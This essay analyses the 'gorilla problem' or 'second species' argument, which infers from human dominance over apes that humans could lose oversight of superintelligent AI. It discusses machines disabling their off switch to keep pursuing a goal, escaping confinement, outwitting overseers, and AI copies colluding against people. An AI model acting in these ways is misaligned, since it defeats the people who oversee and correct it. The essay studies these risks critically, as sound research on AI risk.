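# How much comparisons between species should count as evidence about overseeing superintelligent AI

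## The species-gap argument and the parts of an argument from analogy

The species-gap argument is that humans would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, because humans dominate gorillas, chimpanzees and other less intelligent animals. The argument concerns superintelligent machines, which are AI systems far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. Losing control could include losing oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does.

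The comparison is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in *Human Compatible* (2019), opponents of machinery warn that people will eventually rank as far below their machines as animals now rank below people. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing told his audience to expect machines to take control much as Butler had described. Three recent versions have shaped the current debate.

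### The gorilla problem, the off switch and the second species

Russell calls his version the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

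Russell treats the question in that definition as open. If unease were all anyone had to go on, he writes, the only plausible response would be to curtail AI research, which he thinks unlikely to happen and hard to enforce. So he looks for the reason why better AI might be a bad thing, and he finds it in the objectives people give to machines. King Midas starved because he got exactly what he asked for. A machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once someone has turned it off. Russell uses gorillas only to introduce the problem, and explains it with this separate theory about objectives. In a podcast interview (Russell and Woodson, 2020), he put the worry more directly in terms of control, saying that nobody had yet offered even a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent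 machines forever.

In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that a chimpanzee is, pound for pound, about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of apes depends much more on what humans do than on what apes do. Later in the talk, he considered the objection that people could switch a dangerous system off. One problem, he said, is that they might have come to depend on it. He also asked "why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity", since they certainly had reasons. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

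Bostrom did not discuss another possible explanation. Chimpanzees may have failed to stop humans because they never understood, as a species or as individuals, that humans threatened chimpanzees in general. If so, human cunning had little to do with that failure, and people who can see the danger from AI in advance are in a different position from the chimpanzees.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the argument its other common name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and so control the world to a greater extent than any other species does. AI systems will eventually do better at those same tasks. If they do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo says that this "second species" argument,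 put so briefly, relies on vague concepts, and he goes on to defend a more exact version. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argues, there is a significant chance that

- people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans;
- those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
- their goals will conflict with human ones;
- and the development of such systems will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

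None of these four claims mentions an animal, but Ngo compares AI development with human evolution throughout his report. He does so because he considers humans the best available example of general intelligence, though he concedes that the two processes are not fully analogous.

### The premises

For a version in which the animals carry some of the weight, one has to go to AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list from a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Its second species argument has four steps, here lightly reworded and labelled by subject:

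1. Humans dominate other animal species primarily because humans have superior cognitive and coordination abilities. (*About animals.*)
2. Therefore, if another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way. (*From animals to any newcomer.*)
3. AI will essentially be such a species. (*About AI.*)
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans. (*About AI.*)

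Step 1 makes a causal claim about why humans dominate gorillas. The argument needs this claim because the fact of human dominance alone gives no basis for predicting what a machine would do. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as the standard explanation for human dominance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks it debatable whether "intelligence" is the best explanation, even if it includes accumulated culture and technology.

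Step 2 does not follow from step 1. A cause that produced dominance once, among animals that evolved side by side, may not produce it again when the less capable party built the more capable one. The word "species" makes this gap in the argument easy to miss. AI Impacts is right to put the word in quotation marks, because an AI system does not breed, did not evolve in competition with humans for food and territory, and comes into existence when a company decides to train it. The two sides mostly dispute whether these facts affect the outcome.

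### Dominance, oversight and harm

People who use the comparison often fail to distinguish three conclusions: that humans lose dominance, meaning some other party now has the largest say in what happens on Earth; that humans lose oversight, in the sense defined above; and that humans are worse off. A longer wiki entry, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, merges two of them in a single step, in which humans lose control over the future and the future loses most of its value. AI Impacts is more careful in its "loss of control via inferiority" argument, in which people hand more and more decisions to more competent machines. There it includes a separate premise that a future outside human control would probably be bad for humans.

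Someone can expect containment to fail without expecting harm. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would sooner or later escape any confinement, but he is fairly optimistic because he thinks people could build one that shares their values and would be safe even after it escaped. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They find that most writers on "loss of control" mean losing control of the AI system itself. They instead define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people could lose control through disruption by AI systems that control nothing, or keep it without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

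Of the three cases, the ape case is the one directly about dominance. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it, and the animals' survival depends on human decisions.

Humans have wiped out many species. They also nearly lost the mountain gorilla in the 1980s, but conservation brought its numbers back up to around 1,000, according to a discussion of Russell's problem in Information Matters. Human dominance made both the harm and the rescue possible. The gorilla's prospects have depended on what humans happened to want, which changed within a few decades.

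The ape case offers almost no direct evidence about oversight, although it is often used to argue that oversight will fail. No ape ever inspected a human's reasoning, corrected a human's training or held a human back until the human had passed a test, so the source case contains no overseer who tried and was outwitted. Two explanations fit it equally well. Superior ability may defeat any check that a less able party could devise, or humans may have come to dominate partly because nothing was checking them. An argument from gorillas to the failure of oversight needs a reason from outside the ape case to prefer the first explanation.

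### Source, target and Hesse's two columns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects; the source has some further feature, called the projected feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. Anyone assessing the argument has to weigh the known similarities against the known differences. There are usually also facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart.

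The Encyclopedia's running example comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as Earth does, and several have moons. Reid concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they might be inhabited.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 writing an argument from analogy as a table with a column for each case. Horizontal relations are similarities across the columns, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect features within a column, such as any causal link between having a moon and supporting life. Reid listed several horizontal relations but hardly any vertical ones, so his list, though accurate, gives little reason to expect life on Mars.

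Counting similarities does not fix an argument of that kind. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but this is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do. Hesse therefore required that the vertical relations in the source be causal, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target.

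Here is the species-gap argument in her format.

| | Source case: apes and humans | Target case: humans and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Similarities** | Humans have much greater general cognitive ability than apes | Superintelligence has much greater cognitive ability than humans, by definition |
| | The more capable party descends from ancestors of the less capable one | The more capable party comes out of the work of the less capable one |
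| **Differences** | Apes did nothing intentional to steer human evolution | People choose how to design, train and test AI systems |
| | Apes had no warning | People have discussed the danger since at least 1872 |
| | The skull and the body's energy supply limit the size of a brain | A computer can fill a warehouse |
| **Unsettled** | Humans have drives and goals of their own | Superintelligence may or may not have goals of its own |
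| **Causal relation within the case** | Greater ability gave humans dominance (the usual explanation) | Greater ability would give AI dominance (assumed) |
| **Projected feature** | Humans dominate apes | Superintelligence dominates humans |

The AI Impacts premises fit this table. The claim about why humans dominate is the vertical relation in the left column, and the claim that AI will be a more able "species" is the first horizontal relation. The remaining step, which does not follow, copies the vertical relation from the left column into the right.

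Reid's contemporaries could also observe Mars, but no superintelligence exists, so the right-hand column contains no observations of one. Its first entry is true by definition, and others are extrapolations from present AI systems. Most of what anyone can observe in this argument is in the left-hand column.

Computers, unlike brains, don't have to fit inside a skull, which makes the position of humans look worse than that of apes. But humans build AI themselves, which seems to count in their favour, and Carlsmith regards this as an important reason for caution about the comparison. Russell makes a similar observation about the analogy with the arrival of superior aliens, noting that people have some say over AI, unlike aliens.

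Hesse's last requirement is that the target should not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations. A difference that breaks this rule is a critical difference, because it removes the reason to expect the same outcome. The leading candidate is that humans create AI, but being able to shape a system helps only to the extent that people are good at it. If Russell is right that people cannot state their purposes completely, the makers of a superintelligence might steer it carefully and still end up in the gorillas' position. The difference is real, but whether it is critical depends on facts about AI engineering, which cannot be learned by studying apes.

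### Two roles for the comparison

An intuition pump is Daniel Dennett's term for a story or example meant to draw out a judgment rather than prove it. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes one in the caption accompanying this argument. It describes an orangutan using a stick to get at juice while humans use tools, buildings and organised effort to control the orangutan, and asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, had they had the choice. Most readers will immediately answer no. Carlsmith has also called the second species argument an intuition pump, and one he likes. Dennett advised varying the details of an intuition pump to see whether the judgment changes. Would the answer be the same if the orangutans had bred humans over many generations for docility, could read some of their thoughts, and released only those who passed long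 trials? Some readers will now hesitate, because their first answer rested partly on the orangutans' helplessness and not just on the gap in intelligence. Used this way, the comparison brings out what a person already believes about power and ability, but adds no evidence.

A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency of outcomes is used to estimate the chance of a new one. For example, a lender can estimate a restaurant's chance of surviving its first three years from the share of comparable restaurants that did. Forecasters call this the outside view because it sets aside the details of the case at hand. If the ape comparison is used this way, it supplies one data point, in which a much more intelligent kind of creature appeared and came to dominate the rest. One case is very little data, and the number of cases depends on how the class is defined. AI Impacts notes that elephants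 are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. The frequency is one out of one if the class includes only humans, but it drops if pairs like elephants and beetles are included.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two things an analogy can do, which correspond roughly to these roles: show that a hypothesis deserves investigation, or give it some degree of probability. Few people on either side deny that the gorilla problem deserves investigation, but the two sides disagree about the probability.

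AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports how members of the public changed their estimates of the danger from AI after seeing arguments for AI risk. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as change that comes too fast or dangerous technologies that spread too widely. The second species argument raised estimates less, as did other arguments about hostile new agents. The survey measured only persuasion, and an argument can persuade people more or less than it should.

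Readers of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether to measure an argument by the probability of catastrophe a person would hold after hearing it alone, or by the factor by which it should multiply the odds. One reader objected to factors because the arguments overlap, so someone who has already accepted one of them should move less on hearing the next. This objection applies with some force to the comparison with apes. Nearly everyone who hears the comparison already knew that humans dominate gorillas, and a person who has also thought about what intelligence makes possible may already have taken most of the argument into account. It is unclear whether hearing the comparison should change that person's estimate at all, or how much it should raise the estimate of someone who had never connected the gorillas' situation with AI.

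## The view that humans and apes are a real precedent

Some writers on AI risk treat humans' rise over the other apes as an observation of what intelligence does, and so as a reason to revise one's estimate of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used this comparison for many years. The case for this view is that a large gap in general ability has already been decisive once, without greater strength or any ill will, that there is a good explanation of why, and that this precedent refutes arguments that nothing of the kind can happen.

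### A gap that has already occurred

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three or four times as large, yet they can learn a far wider range of things. The LessWrong wiki entry *General intelligence* illustrates this with bees, which build hives by instinct, and beavers, which build dams. A human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. This breadth makes the comparison between humans and chimpanzees more relevant to superintelligence than a hawk's advantage over a mouse, which is limited to a few things. Humans came to outdo chimpanzees at tasks that no ancestor of either had faced.

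Humans' advantage over apes did not depend on strength or malice. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, and farmers who clear a forest generally want the land and have nothing against the apes living there. Yudkowsky expects something similar from AI, which "does not hate you, but neither does it love you", because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. Anyone who dismisses the danger because computers have no muscles and feel no anger therefore has to explain why the chimpanzees' strength and the farmers' lack of anger didn't protect the apes. However, the precedent doesn't show that an AI could be dangerous without wanting anything, because the farmers wanted the land.

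On this view, the gap was decisive because better minds predict more, plan further ahead and invent tools that others cannot anticipate. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone shown the design in 1517 would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure and temperature are related. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger.

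This example is more directly relevant to oversight than human dominance alone, because an overseer who cannot tell what a plan is for will struggle to veto it. But the householder of 1517 could feel the cold air once the machine was running, and could refuse to have it in the house. Whether people could protect themselves in the same way depends on whether a bad plan's effects appear in time to stop it.

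### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until the systems far exceed human ability. Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, because every mind is specialised for its own problems. He also argued that body, upbringing and culture limit what a mind can do, and that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world.

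Yudkowsky responded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by asking why several of Chollet's arguments don't also rule out humans greatly outperforming chimpanzees. Chimpanzees' bodies and surroundings limit them too, yet humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees. Chollet suggested that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and Yudkowsky asked why that doesn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has failed to build a rocket, but that does not show that no human can walk on the Moon.

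The comparison between humans and apes is a good test of any argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible. If the argument's premises held for apes before humans appeared, and its conclusion turned out to be false, then the argument is invalid, whatever the truth about AI. One counterexample is enough, even though computers are very unlike apes. This is probably the comparison's strongest use, but it can only defeat a claim of impossibility. Someone who drops that claim could still put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 1% or at 90%.

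The test also works only when the premises are true of chimpanzees, and one of Chollet's main premises arguably isn't. He thinks that human problem-solving ability resides mostly in civilisation, meaning books, tools and other people, and that brains were never the bottleneck. Chimpanzees have very little of this, so a reader who agrees with Chollet can accept that humans far outperform chimpanzees and credit culture for the difference. Yudkowsky therefore needs a different example, and he uses AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. In three days, it surpassed everything that generations of human players had learned. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same to human knowledge of how to reason or do science. He may be right, but a Go program can score every practice game exactly, and the example has nothing to do with apes.

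Yudkowsky answers Chollet's point about people with very high IQs by saying that all humans are essentially the same model of car with the same engine, so the differences between them provide little evidence about what other designs could do. The same idea underlies his scale of intelligence, which places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with the chimpanzee far below.

### The hominid record as data

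Yudkowsky (2013) used human evolution more quantitatively in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how much further a mind improves when it uses its abilities to improve itself. If each step takes ten times as much effort as the last, an intelligence explosion fizzles out. Fossils and living apes provide some evidence about how steeply the required effort rises.

One piece of evidence is that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. Another is that the human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so human abilities did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

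Yudkowsky's third argument is about energy. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking would add little to an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, or if more brain tissue would add little thinking, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that improvements in how the brain worked made extra brain tissue a better use of energy, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

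Yudkowsky sees limits to this evidence. The most impressive gains all come from a single species. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work, so we can learn "very little quantitatively" from the difference in size about what a larger brain alone would achieve. He also says we need to correct for a selection effect, because on planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is around to notice how hard it was.

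The hominid record has another limit, which matters more for the species-gap argument. It is evidence about how quickly ability can grow, but not about what happens to those left behind. A person could accept the whole energy argument and still expect people to keep control of the resulting systems. Yudkowsky himself separates these questions, saying that whether a very powerful AI would be good or bad depends on its goals.

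Yudkowsky also uses chimpanzees to argue against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a future economy to grow mainly by copying human-like minds in great numbers. Yudkowsky objected that any reasonable theory of growth has to fit the fact that no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output, which suggests that better minds matter more than additional ones. He makes a related point in the MIRI reply with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. If this holds for AI, adding more human reviewers would do little to close a gap in ability. But an overseer may only have to recognise a dangerous action or refuse to carry it out, whereas Kasparov's opponents had to outplay him.

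### The 2025 book and the charge of arguing by analogy

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The online supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1* lists the first chapter's title as "Humanity's Special Power", which refers to intelligence.

The supplement mostly uses comparisons with animals to show that certain words mean something. *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points out that humans have built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees haven't, so it is useful to point at humans and say "that level". *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* admits to having no formal definition of generality, but infers that it exists because people build skyscrapers and moon rockets without having evolved to do so.

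*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* comes closer to a prediction. It discusses whether AI might pass some threshold and suddenly become far more capable, as human ancestors apparently did, and says that if this can happen with humans, "it can probably happen with AIs too". It then considers whether a model three or four times larger might be enough, like the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's, but adds "Or maybe not!", since it might take an entirely different architecture. It concludes from the human case that such thresholds exist, but says that nobody knows where they are for AI.

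When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked why the helpfulness of present chatbots shouldn't give people hope, Soares described another comparison from the book, an analogy to human evolution. It concerns what a training process leads a system to want, whereas the gorilla comparison concerns what a more capable party can do. The book's argument depends on both, because a system with great power but harmless wants would not produce the outcome in the book's title.

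Critics often accuse people who reason this way of arguing by analogy. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in 2013, when he proposed to study the intelligence explosion by looking for underlying causes, "not by pursuing analogies to allegedly similar historical events". He objected that everyone picks a different analogy. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson chose transitions such as farming and industry, and one online commenter chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Yudkowsky wanted a causal model that would fit all the known cases at once, including human evolution.

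This answer is respectable, and it changes how the ape comparison is used as evidence. The difference between humans and apes becomes one of the facts that a theory of intelligence has to explain, and the prediction about AI then comes from the theory. Yudkowsky's own standard rules out predicting directly from the comparison. He says that forecasting from past cases works poorly when the new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from one another, and a superintelligent computer would differ from a human far more than a human differs from a chimpanzee.

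### Ngo's premises without the apes

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, as the previous section described, replaces the comparison between humans and apes with four claims about AI. The report's conclusion gives grounds for each claim that researchers can investigate without that comparison. Ngo thinks AI systems will pursue large-scale goals because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour and some of the resulting goals will generalise to a larger scope. He expects those goals to conflict with human ones because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Whether the systems then gain control depends partly on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate.

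In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also set out the standard argument without comparing species. Like Russell, they begin with the difficulty of stating what people want and with an AI's reasons to protect itself. They add that the AI may improve itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. It would then be so much better at planning, persuasion and other skills that people would find it virtually impossible to regain control.

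The comparison still supports the argument somewhat, mainly at that last step. Someone who doubts that a large advantage in thinking would lead to control over the physical world will want an example, and humans are the obvious one. Ngo similarly calls human history the main reason to expect AGI to be a major event at all. The comparison gives much less support to the claims about goals. Assuming for each claim that the earlier ones hold, Ngo is most confident that people will build much more intelligent systems and least confident that these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He also worries that his arguments about goals rely too heavily on treating AI as if it were human.

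Ngo says that human success took both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". If he is right, the human precedent gives little reason to expect dominance from a system that has the intelligence but lacks the drive.

### How often people rely on the gap in intelligence

If people who fear AI relied mainly on the gap in intelligence, they would presumably mention it often when explaining their fears. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, offers a rough check. Its September 2026 revision covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and broke the reasoning into chains of premises leading to conclusions. A third model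 compared their work and settled on a final version. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models grouped the chains behind these conclusions by causal story. One group, "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable", contained six chains from four speakers. In this story, AI surpasses human intelligence, and humans cannot control it because a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings.

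| Causal story | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| Runaway technology outpaces human control | 11 | 10 |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | 10 | 10 |
| Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | 6 | 4 |

The catalogue lists 115 chains under pessimistic stories, and about one in twenty of them are about the intelligence gap. Stories about what an AI would want, or about technology moving too fast, are more common.

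These figures suggest that, on this podcast at least, few guests based their pessimism on the intelligence gap alone. They don't measure how often guests mentioned gorillas or chimpanzees. The wording of the intelligence-gap story includes no animals, and a guest could have brought up apes while making one of the other arguments. The models also worked from summaries, which could easily have omitted a passing comparison.

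The study also includes an example of conflicting analogies. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, compared AI to turbojets, which engineers made safe by refining them over decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, compared it to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues classified the clash as a by-product of a disagreement about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. On that reading, each man's analogy expressed a forecast he already held. Many people who find the gorilla comparison convincing may also be drawn to it because it fits a forecast they already hold.

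### How much weight these authors claim

Yudkowsky claims less for the comparison than his confident tone suggests. He says at the start of the MIRI reply that he is only judging whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Near the end he remarks that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and calls the prospect of a similar gap between humans and AI "a matter of legitimate concern". In the LessWrong discussion *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a commenter wrote that one of his earlier parables showed that radical change was possible but not that it was probable, and that Yudkowsky freely admitted this. In the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a sympathetic reader found the comparison in the Chollet reply "pretty compelling" but was unhappy with a sample size of one.

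Ngo thinks human history shows that AGI would matter enormously, but that the case for losing control rests on premises that still have "big question marks" over them. He distinguishes how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. In an illustration he borrows from Stuart Russell, people receive a message from space that aliens will land within the century. They might doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility, but they should still put a great deal of effort into preparing. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky quantifies how much the comparison alone should raise anyone's estimate that humans will lose control.

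## The view that the comparison illustrates or misleads but does not support its conclusion

Some writers would say that the comparison should raise the estimate very little, or not at all. Some of them think it is a good intuition pump that people can keep using as long as nobody mistakes it for proof. Others think people should mostly stop using it, because listeners come away believing things about AI that nobody has argued for. The two groups disagree more about how the comparison affects listeners than about gorillas or AI.

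### Carlsmith's two-sentence argument

In the first essay of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) describes the second species argument as the most succinct argument for AI risk. His version has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic", but he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. If he has time for a third, he may add that people won't be able to stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflict with human interests.

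That third sentence contains most of the argument, and a listener can ask why the goals would conflict or why nobody could stop the systems. The AI Impacts version concludes that AI will dominate humans. That conclusion needs much more support than Carlsmith's "that's scary," because people can reasonably fear an outcome that is far too unlikely to forecast.

Carlsmith also discusses what the comparison leaves out. People sometimes compare advanced AI to aliens on their way to Earth, but he points out that "we get to build the aliens in question". Most of the essay is about the second species argument's focus on conflict, in which the newcomer appears mainly as a threat. Carlsmith considers two documentaries about other ways of meeting an animal. In *My Octopus Teacher*, a filmmaker visits a wild octopus every day until she is willing to ride on his hand. In *Grizzly Man*, an activist spends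 thirteen summers among bears he loves, until one kills and eats him. Carlsmith thinks the activist was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but that seeing them this way did not make them any safer.

He expects AI systems to differ from bears, though, because they will speak in expressive human voices, and sufficiently superintelligent ones will understand people better than their friends or therapists do. Developers will have trained the systems to seem human, and the systems may have incentives to seem more human than they are. Someone who imagines humans losing control the way gorillas did will watch for an open contest over land and resources, and might overlook a system that its overseers like and see no reason to check.

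### What an intuition pump can do

Dennett first used the term "intuition pump" as a criticism. In John Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he recalls applying it to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about whether a computer that follows rules can understand language. But he considers intuition pumps fine when people use them correctly, and his examples include Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon. He knows of no philosopher who thinks either is a sound argument, yet both have shaped how people think about a problem. In a talk for Big Think, he called intuition pumps "persuasion machines" and said they are particularly valuable when people are confused about what the right questions are.

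A story can show that something is possible. The history of humans and apes shows that one species can come to depend on a more intelligent one that means it no harm. This supports the argument only weakly, because the opposite is usually possible too. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has written a story about humans who are devoted to ants. The narrator rushes to spear an anteater, caring more about killing it than about his own safety. When the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do. The story makes it easy to imagine a stronger species that serves a weaker one and still fails it. Conitzer's story is fiction, whereas humans really did come to dominate apes, but neither example indicates how likely its outcome is for AI.

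A comparison can also help people find out where they disagree. Suppose two people agree that orangutans should not have felt safe inventing humans, but only one of them is worried about AI. The unworried one says that people, unlike orangutans, will design the system in question. The worried one replies that the designers of current systems don't understand how those systems work inside. They now know that they disagree about whether making a system gives people control of it, and they can discuss that without the comparison.

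Finally, a comparison can suggest something to investigate. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) considers human learning a better metaphor than statistics for deep learning, the method behind most current AI. This metaphor suggests that AI systems should benefit greatly from a curriculum, as schoolchildren do. Barak had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do, so he stopped trusting the metaphor on that point but otherwise kept it.

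Barak recommends limiting each comparison to a particular aspect of AI or a particular type of AI system. He has no doubt that people will eventually be able to think of some AI as an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that this description will fit every powerful AI, or even most of them. Anyone who calls AI "a new species" extends the description from some AIs to all of them, probably without noticing.

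Dennett treated the reaction a story produces as only a starting point. *Science as Intuition Pump* (Williams and Barwich, 2025) explains that he gave intuitions no privileged status. He thought that at best they clarify what our everyday concepts imply, and that people should revise them in the light of science. The feeling that the orangutans were in danger draws on everyday concepts of power and cleverness, which people learned from dealing with other people and animals. Those concepts may not apply to a machine.

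### Barnett's golden retriever

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, argues in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024) that many analogies used to discuss AI risk mainly confuse people. He lists ten, including Stuart Russell's superior aliens, Geoffrey Hinton's nuclear weapons and Norbert Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice. The gorilla problem isn't on the list, but his objections apply to it.

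Barnett says that people use analogies to explain a new concept, to put a picture in someone's head, or to base an estimate on an example from a reference class. He thinks the first two uses are generally bad as arguments, even when they are good explanations. The third can be an argument, but a weak one until someone has searched for all the relevant examples. Speakers can easily shift from the second use to the third when they make the gorilla comparison. They ask the audience to picture a gorilla's situation, and a few sentences later they cite it as something that "has already happened once".

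Barnett also accuses people of choosing their analogies selectively. His main example is an 80,000 Hours podcast interview in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. She mentioned chimpanzees that had lived with people for years, gone for walks and visited grocery stores, until something frightened them and they killed the people who had raised them. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid", and suspects it was because a retriever would have undermined her thesis. He accepts that the chimpanzee example shows that an AI could turn on the people who trained it, but sees no reason to think the example makes this plausible.

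Cotra preferred to compare AI to animals rather than to ordinary tools such as Google Maps because developers produce AI systems through a search process they don't understand. She said this feels much more like breeding or raising an animal than like writing a program. But people bred golden retrievers by keeping the dogs that were friendly and easy to train over many generations, and AI companies likewise select for helpfulness. AI therefore seems more like a retriever than a chimpanzee in how it is selected. However, people have had thousands of years to get to know dogs and only a few years with AI, which makes the chimpanzee the closer match in that respect.

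In a comment on Barnett's essay, Chris Leong defended the chimpanzee example as a correction for people who think good "parenting" is enough to produce a moral AI, because it reminds them that appearances can be deceptive. Barnett agreed that they can be, but saw no particularly strong reason to think they were in this case.

Cotra's comparison differs from the species-gap argument because her chimpanzee stands for the AI, and the danger comes from its unfamiliar impulses. In the species-gap argument, the ape stands for humanity, which is in danger because the other party is more capable. To test that argument with Barnett's dog, humanity must therefore take the dog's place. A pet retriever usually lives comfortably, but it has little say in what the household does and cannot inspect or correct its owner. Replacing the gorilla with a retriever makes the outcome much less harmful, but the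 weaker party still neither dominates nor oversees the stronger one.

### How an unstated assumption gets in

Barnett's deeper complaint is that a vivid picture leads an audience to adopt extra beliefs, whatever the speaker intended. People sometimes call this smuggling in an assumption. It happens when a conclusion depends on some feature of the source case and the audience assumes, without being given a reason, that the target shares it.

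The word "species" provides an example. The wiki entry on the second species argument by AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, since only one of them can be. A listener might reason from this as follows:

1. AI will be like a second species. (*The listener accepts this because AI systems will be numerous and very capable.*)
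2. When humans and gorillas compete, all the humans are on one side. (*This comes from the listener's picture of the source case.*)
3. So all the AI systems will be on one side too. (*The listener has transferred the feature.*)
4. So humanity will face a single opponent that outmatches it.

The comparison depends on AI systems acting as one group, but nobody argued that they would. Rival companies train AI systems for different customers, and people could use one system to check another. Humans don't quite act as one group toward gorillas either, since some have worked hard to protect gorillas from other humans.

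The assumption that AI systems from competing developers will side with one another against people could still be true. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a million copies of one model might end up working together like a civilisation. That is a reason to believe the assumption, and people can test whether copies of a model cooperate against instructions. The assumption obviously needs evidence once someone states it openly, but a listener who only has the picture of two species may never notice it.

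### Models, extrapolation and other comparisons

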